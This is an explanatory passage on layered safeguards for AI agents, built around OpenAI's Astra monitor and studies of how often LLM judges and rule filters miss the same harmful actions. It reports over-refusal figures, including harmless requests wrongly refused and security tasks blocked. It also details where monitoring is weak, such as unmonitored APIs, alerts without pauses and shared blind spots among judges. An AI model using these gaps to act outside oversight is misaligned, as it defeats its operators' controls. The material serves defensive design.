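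The number of harmful actions that get through depends on what happens to escalated actions the reviewer doesn't answer in time. Suppose the reviewer answers half the requests in time and rejects 90% of the harmful actions among them. If unanswered actions go ahead after an hour, 5.3 of the 20 harmful actions get through on average, or 26.5%. If they stay blocked until somebody answers, the average with the same judge and reviewer falls to 2.3, or 11.5%. Blocking by default is safer, but it also holds up every harmless action that the judge escalates while the reviewer is asleep.

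Astra has a monitor for a different danger, an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the effect of this monitor's verdict varies by product. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The system card and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what can follow when it detects something serious. (The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.)

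| How the customer uses Astra | What a serious detection can lead to |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review it and resume |
| Most tool-using work through the API | The task stops for good |
| API requests that the monitor cannot link into one conversation | An alert to the customer, with no automatic pause |
| The older Chat Completions API | Nothing, because the monitor does not run there |

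An alert that doesn't pause the task counts as a catch only if someone at the customer's company reads it while they can still intervene. The same is true of an overfill alarm at a fuel depot. Even when the monitor can pause the task, OpenAI warns that harmful actions may occur first, because the agent doesn't wait for the monitor's result. A pause that comes ten seconds late is nearly as good as one in time if the agent deleted a folder that has a backup, but it is useless if the agent leaked an invoice.

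It also matters who is asked. The user is a sensible person to ask whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, but a user trying to misuse the model would approve. For misuse, OpenAI relies on the two-tier system, which blocks without asking the user.

### When a layer acts and should not

Engineers call a missed demand a failure of omission. When a safety layer acts although nothing is wrong, they call it a *failure of commission*. A false alarm that leads to action is the usual kind. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed both for systems such as the one at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. In simplified form, their estimate of total risk is

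If either A or B can trigger a shutdown alone, the expected cost per unit of time is (rate of demands × chance that both miss × cost of a miss) + (rate of false shutdowns by A × cost of a false shutdown) + (rate of false shutdowns by B × cost of a false shutdown).

The rate of demands appears only in the first term. If real emergencies are rare, a second protection system has few chances to help, but it can cause a false shutdown on any ordinary day. The third term exists only because the designers added the second system.

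For the same reason, the email agent should have only a limited number of filters. The following table shows the effect of adding independent filters one at a time, when any one of them can stop an action. The error rates and the 10,000 actions are the same as before.

| Filter added | Extra harmful actions stopped | Extra harmless actions stopped | Worth adding if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
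| First | 18 | 200 | 11 false stops |
| Second | 1.8 | 196 | 109 false stops |
| Third | 0.18 | 192 | 1,065 false stops |
| Fourth | 0.018 | 188 | about 10,400 false stops |

Each filter prevents a tenth as much harm as the one before and interrupts the owner almost as often. Preventing the leak of a set of invoices may well be worth 109 interruptions, but it is very unlikely to be worth 10,400. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, every figure in the last column would be about ten times higher. The table also leaves out the cost of running the filters and assumes that they never miss the same cases, so it overstates the value of the later filters.

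The drawbacks are already visible in AI products. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Security work suffers more from false stops, because defenders often need to do what attackers do. When OpenAI applied the two-tier design to cybersecurity in GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it expected to flag some important and valuable uses. On a set of tasks in which defenders build a trial attack to check whether a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. OpenAI thus addresses the false stops by loosening the boundary for people it has checked, while keeping the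 monitoring in place.

A false stop can also be dangerous. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's files may leave some of them in neither place. Designers trying to avoid false alarms can also remove depth without meaning to, as Littlewood and Rushby show with an incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. The plane was over Europe on its way from Hong Kong to London when two engines flamed out. The tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel.

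Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between the tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. The one rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device measured the fuel independently and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the plane's warning computer ignored it unless both main computers registered as failed, and they did not. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better data. The condition made a warning that should have worked by itself depend on the failed system reporting its own failure. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the independent device always trigger the warning.

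Littlewood and Rushby also suggest a monitor that would need no such condition. It would check whether fuel was properly distributed among all the tanks, instead of waiting for a low level in one. Bad distribution shows up early in a flight and seems unlikely when all is well, so the monitor could be allowed to raise the alarm by itself with little risk of false alarms.

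## Why separately built layers fail on the same cases

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that layers err independently. Building layers separately does not guarantee this, because the same case can be hard for both. Two people who have never met can both misread a confusing sentence. An owner who hires two teams and keeps them apart therefore cannot simply multiply their error rates to find how often both will fail.

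Software engineers learnt in the 1980s, from studies of N-version programming, that separately built programs can fail on the same cases. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

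### How much two layers overlap

Suppose two layers on the same path miss a randomly chosen harmful case with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both miss it is

p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

If the layers miss cases independently, their joint miss rate is p₁·p₂. The correlation between their misses, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation coefficient of two columns of test results, one for each layer, with a 1 for each case the layer misses and a 0 for each case it catches. φ is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the joint miss rate is above p₁·p₂, and negative if it is below.

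This formula rearranges the definition of φ, so it holds for any two layers and any mix of cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same result in terms of the covariance of the misses, which equals φ times the square root in the formula.

A small correlation does more damage when the layers are good. The following table compares pairs of equally good layers with φ = 0.1.

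| Each layer misses | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if φ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

φ cannot reach 1 if the two miss rates differ, because the layers cannot both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))). For layers that miss 1% and 10%, the limit is 0.30. At that value, every case that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one, so the worse one adds nothing. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same φ of 0.30 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, and the second layer still stops most of what the first lets through. A reported φ therefore means little without the two miss rates.

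### Some cases are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs written in complete isolation will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same argument applies to safety layers.

1. Imagine every layer that a team might have built for a certain job. The *difficulty* of a case x, written θ(x), is the proportion of these layers that would miss it.
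2. Pick two of the layers at random, without letting one choice affect the other. This is the mathematical version of two teams that never communicate. The chance that both miss case x is θ(x)².
3. Nobody knows which case will come next, so average over all of them. A single layer's miss rate is the average of θ, and the joint miss rate is the average of θ².
4. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The joint miss rate is therefore (average of θ)² + Var(θ).

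The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and each layer misses 1% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones.

- Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%.
- Multiplying the two rates predicts that both layers miss 0.35% of cases.
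- The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as high.

The teams did nothing wrong, and their layers still fail independently on any particular case. But if the first layer misses a case, there is an 85% chance that the case is a hard one, so the chance that the second layer will also miss it rises from 5.9% to 42.5%. In the formula above, φ is 0.39.

Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly. A third layer brings it down to 1.25%, and each further layer roughly halves it, because nearly all the remaining misses are hard cases. It takes five layers to get below the 0.35% that multiplication predicted for two. In a hypothetical example by Eckhardt and Lee, where each program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the 5 that would have been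 enough if failures were independent.

A majority vote can even do worse than a single layer. If 60% of the possible layers would miss a certain kind of case, a randomly chosen layer misses it 60% of the time and a two-out-of-three vote misses it 64.8% of the time. The miss rate approaches 100% as more layers vote.

Misses are correlated because cases vary in difficulty, not because they are difficult on average. Layers that missed 40% of every kind of case would perform poorly, but their misses would be independent. φ is therefore not a measure of safety. If every case in the example were hard, each layer would miss half of them and the pair would miss a quarter. The misses would be independent (φ = 0), but ten times as many harmful cases would get through.

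Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of layers that teams might have built. Two particular layers may fail on entirely different cases, but the owner cannot assume this without testing them.

### Making different cases hard

The two teams in that model could have chosen any method, so what tends to be hard for one tends to be hard for the other. An owner who tells them to use different methods may be able to change this. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The joint miss rate becomes

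pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where the covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which the two functions are identical.

Suppose each layer still finds 10% of cases hard, and still misses half of those and 1% of the rest, but the layers no longer find the same cases hard. Each layer's miss rate stays at 5.9%.

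| Cases that are hard for both layers | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% of all cases (complete overlap) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

If 1% of cases are hard for both layers, as expected by chance, the covariance is zero and multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the correct joint failure rate. If no cases are hard for both, the two layers fail together a third as often as independent layers would.

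For the email agent, an LLM judge may misjudge a request that sounds legitimate. The program suggested earlier, which searches sent mail for invoice numbers, isn't affected by how the request sounds, but it will miss an invoice that the agent has put into a picture. Pairing the judge with this program is more promising than pairing it with a second LLM judge, even one from another company.

A weak second layer can still be useful if its failures are unrelated to the first layer's. In the example with complete overlap, each layer misses 5.9% of all cases, but the second misses 42.5% of those that get past the first. An unrelated layer that misses 40% of all cases, regardless of difficulty, would therefore be a slightly better second layer. If the unrelated layer missed 60%, the pair would let 3.5% of cases through, which is more than two layers of the original kind would.

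Littlewood, Popov and Strigini think it is reasonable to assume that different methods produce somewhat different difficulty functions, so that the pair does better than Eckhardt and Lee's formula suggests. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They also warn that the advantage of mixing methods applies to systems in which any one layer is enough. In a two-out-of-three vote, mixing methods can make the result worse.

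Testing can also reduce the differences between layers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. If an owner tunes two filters on the same list of known attacks, both will get better at catching those attacks, and the attacks they still miss may be much the same.

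### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they emailed any questions so that nobody would pass on hints in conversation.

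Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

The students' programs rarely failed. Six never did, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

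Pairs of programs ranged from nearly independent to far from independent, as these three examples from the published counts show. Each example pairs a program from Virginia with one from Irvine.

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 | 0.001 |

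Programs 8 and 20 were written at opposite ends of the country, yet program 20 failed on every input that made program 8 fail, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Their φ of 0.59 is the highest possible for two programs with those failure rates.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds. More than one programmer handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

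Having several versions still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random would both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 702 for one program, so adding the second cuts failures by a factor of about 54. But if the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on only 0.36 inputs in a million. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of 36.

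These are averages, and an owner's particular system may do better or worse. Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs would have done in a majority vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The argument over the experiment

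The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections at length and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the testers may have chosen difficult inputs.

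The critics also reported that identical faults had been rare in their own work. This does not refute the finding, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Testing for independence requires counting the failures that coincide, and Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA group had counted them.

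Another objection was that a majority vote gives a wrong result only if the failed programs produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. The objection is even weaker for safety filters. A filter that either allows or blocks an action has only one way to miss a harmful one, so two filters that both miss it give the same wrong answer.

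The complaint that the experiment used students and a small problem is fairer, since the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. But a larger study led by NASA soon found again that failures were not independent. Eckhardt and colleagues, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 programs from four universities on more than 900,000 inputs. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Majority votes among three programs again did much better than single programs, with an average failure rate of 0.02% compared with 0.6%.

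Experience in industry also suggests that diversity is useful. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that used diversity. This doesn't show how useful diversity is, because nobody knows how the same aircraft would have done with one well-tested version.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research has found no simple upper limit on the correlation between two layers' failures. An engineer therefore cannot look up the overlap for a new pair and has to measure the pair as a whole, as researchers have begun to do for AI safeguards. Measurement becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical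 Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level. Littlewood and Rushby found a partial way round the problem for pairs in which one layer is simple enough that it may have no faults.

### When the layers share something

Two layers can both fail on a case because it is hard, even if they share nothing but the problem. A *common-cause failure* comes from something else they share, such as the one gauge that the two fuel alarms took their reading from. Layers can also share a power supply, a supplier who sends both a faulty update, or a technician who sets both wrongly. If the specification is wrong, two teams can follow it perfectly and build the same mistake into both layers.

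Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Shared inputs can be just as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. It resulted from a poor method of filtering false spikes out of the data on the angle of the oncoming air. The filtering software had no diverse backup, so it was a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

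Difficulty and common causes both make misses coincide, so the formula with φ does not distinguish between them, but they need different remedies. Giving each layer its own power supply removes one common cause but does not make any hard case easier. An engineer can look for common causes before anything has failed by listing what the layers share. The NRC tells its analysts to look for groups of components that are similar in features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Hard cases are more difficult to identify in advance and may be found only when somebody compares test results case by case.

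Some events can be described as either hard cases or common causes. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) discusses Hughes's model of hardware failure, in which the operating environment has the same role as the difficult case has for software. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. An engineer could call a flooded pump room either a hard case or a common cause. The mathematics is the same either way, and it is more useful to ask whether the second pump could be installed somewhere dry.

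### The beta factor

The usual way to allow for common causes is the *beta factor*, β, which is the proportion of a component's failures that come from causes affecting its whole group. If each of two components fails on a fraction p of demands, the probability that both fail is approximately

β·p + ((1−β)·p)²

Suppose two components each fail on 1% of demands and β is 10%. Shared causes then disable both on 0.1% of demands. Each also fails for its own reasons on 0.9% of demands, and these separate failures coincide on about 0.008% of demands. Both components therefore fail together on about 0.108% of demands, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding a third component of the same kind would barely help, because the shared causes would still disable all three on 0.1% of demands. For two layers with the same low miss rate, β nearly equals φ, which is 0.099 here.

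Littlewood cites industrial data in which β lies between 0.07 and 0.4. He also gives the example of a two-out-of-three system that must keep its failures below one in a thousand demands. If its components failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands. A realistic allowance for common causes lowers that limit to below 0.5%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives beta factors for the oil industry based on operating experience, with checklists for each type of equipment.

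PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation for a reliability program, explains that the beta-factor model allows only for components that fail individually and for the failure of the whole group. The model therefore cannot represent a shared cause that disables two layers out of four. Alpha-factor models avoid this by using a separate number for each size of joint failure.

β also does not identify the cause of failure. A value of 10% could come from a shared power supply or from careless maintenance, which need different fixes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses an approach that explicitly includes the causes of failure in the calculation.

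Engineers also tend to treat β as constant while they improve a component, and Littlewood doubts that this is safe. Suppose a team reduces each component's separate failures from 0.9% to 0.09% of demands but does nothing about the shared causes. Each component now fails on 0.19% of demands instead of 1%. An engineer who still used a β of 10% would estimate that both fail together on about 0.02% of demands. The true figure is still about 0.1%, because the shared causes remain, and β has risen to 53%.

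## How often AI safeguards miss the same cases

LLM judges, even those built by different companies, often miss the same harmful actions. A rule layer and a judge seem to miss mostly different actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from an experiment on a stack much like the email agent's.

### One rule layer and four judges

Yang tested five layers on 1,119 invented agent actions. One layer compares each action with 174 patterns, and the other four are AI models acting as judges, namely Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or escalate it to a person. The right answer was to block 560 of the actions, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords. The judges did not see the written description that came with each action, because it often named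 the threat.

The following table counts a warning as a miss and an escalation as a catch.

| Pair | Misses of each, of 560 | Both miss | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 and 59 | 29 | 6.2 | 0.43 |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 7 | 7.9 | −0.02 |
| Rule layer and Claude Haiku | 75 and 59 | 9 | 7.9 | 0.02 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Rearranging the formula for joint misses gives

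φ = (0.0518 − 0.1054²) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) = 0.43

The rule layer was a much better second check for Opus than Haiku was, although an owner comparing miss rates alone would have chosen Haiku. The rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions, more than either judge. But of the 59 harmful actions that Opus let through, the rule layer also let through only 7 (12%), while Haiku let through 29 (about half). Opus and the rule layer together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

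Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge.

### How many layers a stack is worth

φ describes two layers at a time. For stacks of any size, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is the number of independent layers that would miss the same share of cases. Each of these imaginary layers has the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, g. The formula is

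number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the Haiku and Opus judges, g is 10.5%, so two independent layers with that miss rate would both miss 1.1% of cases. Together, the two judges missed 5.2%, which the formula converts to 1.32 independent layers. Adding the second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent layer.

Two layers that miss exactly the same cases score 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible score, or floor, is higher. For example, a layer that misses 10% of cases and one that misses 52.9% score 1.57 even if the second misses every case that the first misses. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with its floor.

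Yang's main results use a stricter scoring rule, which counts an escalation as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Harmful actions that every layer missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 35 to 53 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
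| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

By this scoring, the rule layer paired with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. A score slightly above 2 for a pair means the two layers missed fewer of the same cases than independent layers would. The last row is very uncertain because it is based on two actions.

Like φ, the measure describes how separate the layers' misses are, not how safe the stack is. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases score 2, but they let through far more cases than Haiku and Opus, which score 1.32.

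Pairing judges from different vendors barely helped. The pairs with GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the all-Claude pairs, but Yang had collected GPT-5.5's verdicts earlier, in larger batches and without recording the model version. Yang had complete records for a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, which judged two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, almost the same as pairs of Claude models.

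### Accuracy that adds nothing

Improving a layer does not necessarily improve the stack. Yang took each possible group of three judges, added one more layer and counted the harmful actions that the new layer caught after all three judges had missed them. Summed over the four groups, with escalations counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. (The same action can count in more than one group.)

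Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The total stayed at the same 86 actions. The pack had nearly all its effect in the collection about cloud services, where the four judges had already caught every harmful action that it newly caught. The rule layer's score there even fell, because the pack removed only misses that the judges had caught and left the shared ones. In contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions caught 9 that three judges had missed.

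This was only one rule pack, and it caught fewer than 20 additional actions, so other packs could do better. But the result suggests that the email agent's owner should write new patterns for actions the judge has missed, rather than for those the rule layer has missed.

### Five conclusions that depend on scoring

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers each escalated between 2 and 17. The choice of whether to count escalations as catches therefore affects GPT-5.5's results far more than the other layers', and changing that choice altered five of Yang's conclusions.

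| Result | Escalation is a catch | Escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the four judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons that the rule layer and a judge clearly won against two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 caught after the Claude judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
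| Equivalent layers for pairs with GPT-5.5 (other judge pairs scored about 1.2 to 1.3) | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, although the last three are changes of degree. Counting escalations as catches always favoured the judge that escalated most. It also affects the comparison between the rule layer and a larger panel. Counted this way, all four judges together missed only 5 harmful actions, fewer than three of the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge did.

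The experiment had no human reviewer, so its results cannot show which scoring is right. For the email agent, the right scoring depends on what happens to escalations that nobody answers in time.

### Limits of the rule layer's advantage

A φ near zero does not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. The rule layer and the judges missed so few of the same cases that a real connection could have gone undetected. Yang decided before testing that independence would require a miss by one layer to change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a miss by one cutting the odds of a miss by the other to a third, multiplying them by ten, or anything in between. All four pairs met a looser standard, φ below 0.3, but Yang rejected it as a test of independence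 because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related also met it.

The data also favoured the rule layer. Yang developed it, and all three collections of actions came from the same project, which tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when actions in a second exposed gaps. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two collections. In the third, which covered cloud services and other areas the layer was not written for, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses. With escalations counted as misses, stacks with the rule layer did better than two-judge stacks in all 12 comparisons on the second collection, but in only one on the third.

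Combining the collections hid a weak correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses. With escalations counted as catches, the median φ was about 0.09 in the second collection and 0.10 in the third, but 0.00 when Yang pooled all three. The pooled figure was lower because the rule layer and the judges did badly on different collections. The correlations within collections are small enough to be due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat the pooled zero as exact.

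The rule layer's advantage shrank on a set of risky commands from another team. Yang ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 of these commands. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main experiment. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so a judge was still better paired with the rule layer than with another judge.

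The gap between the two kinds of pair persisted when Yang repeated the main experiment with fixed model versions, but the miss rates of individual judges changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main experiment and raised 4 false alarms on the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms in the repeat. Yang had asked for Opus 5 in the main experiment, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. Usually only one field in the log showed the switch, so an owner could test one judge and unknowingly rely on another.

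No attacker adapted to the layers, so all these figures describe fixed sets of actions. The figures also do not explain why the judges miss the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make separately built layers fail together. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how the calculation measured difficulty and scored escalations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributed 71% to 83% of the correlation to difficulty for a set of jailbreak defences under deliberate attack.

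### Shared mistakes across language models

Researchers had found that language models share mistakes before anyone measured this in agent safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

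Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies could still make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. An owner who replaces two mediocre judges with two excellent ones will probably get fewer misses, but a larger share of those misses may be cases that both judges miss.

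Goel and colleagues also found that LLM judges grading answers to exam questions gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. If the same bias affects judgements about actions, an email agent and its judge should not be built on similar models.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how often a stack of safeguards fails. They looked at which wrong answers models choose, but a safety filter only allows or blocks. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used a task closer to a filter's. They asked pairs of models whether claims were true and counted how often both accepted a false one. They tested 15 models from five families, mostly by reading signals inside the models instead of their written answers.

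Pairing models from different families lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading these signals, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, φ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the joint acceptance rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint misses shows why a lower correlation can make so little difference. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims.

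| Change | φ | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Use a model from another family with the same error rate | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Replace one model with a related one that accepts 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

At this error rate, a modest gain in one model's accuracy helps as much as mixing model families. If the model from the new family is slightly less accurate, the benefit of mixing can disappear. Mixing families matters more when errors are rare, because most joint misses then come from correlation between the models' errors.

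Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted a false one. An owner could ask two judges whether the user authorised an action and, separately, whether the user did not authorise it. The check finds only contradictions, so it misses shared errors when each judge's two answers are consistent with each other.

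A new vendor may bring so little independence partly because vendors train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that standards for checking software treat separate organisations as independent, even though they can license the same model or train on the same data. Ghanem proposes testing a builder and its reviewer directly, by comparing how often the reviewer misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If a model reviewing an agent's code misses 30% of the agent's mistakes but 15% of similar mistakes planted by people, the ratio is 2, and the two models share blind spots. Ghanem has not yet measured this ratio, and says the wider claim about models that build, defend and test the same software remains a hypothesis.

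### Panels that vote

Correlated mistakes also limit what a majority vote can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average φ between judges was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

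If the average φ stayed at 0.39, even a very large panel would have only about 2.6 effective votes.

The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs in the main set, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. People often disagreed with each other about these sentences, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

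Kohli's effective votes and Yang's equivalent layers are both near 2, but they measure different things. A vote among nine judges normally needs five to be right, but overlapping controls need only one, which matters when good answers are in the minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct minority.

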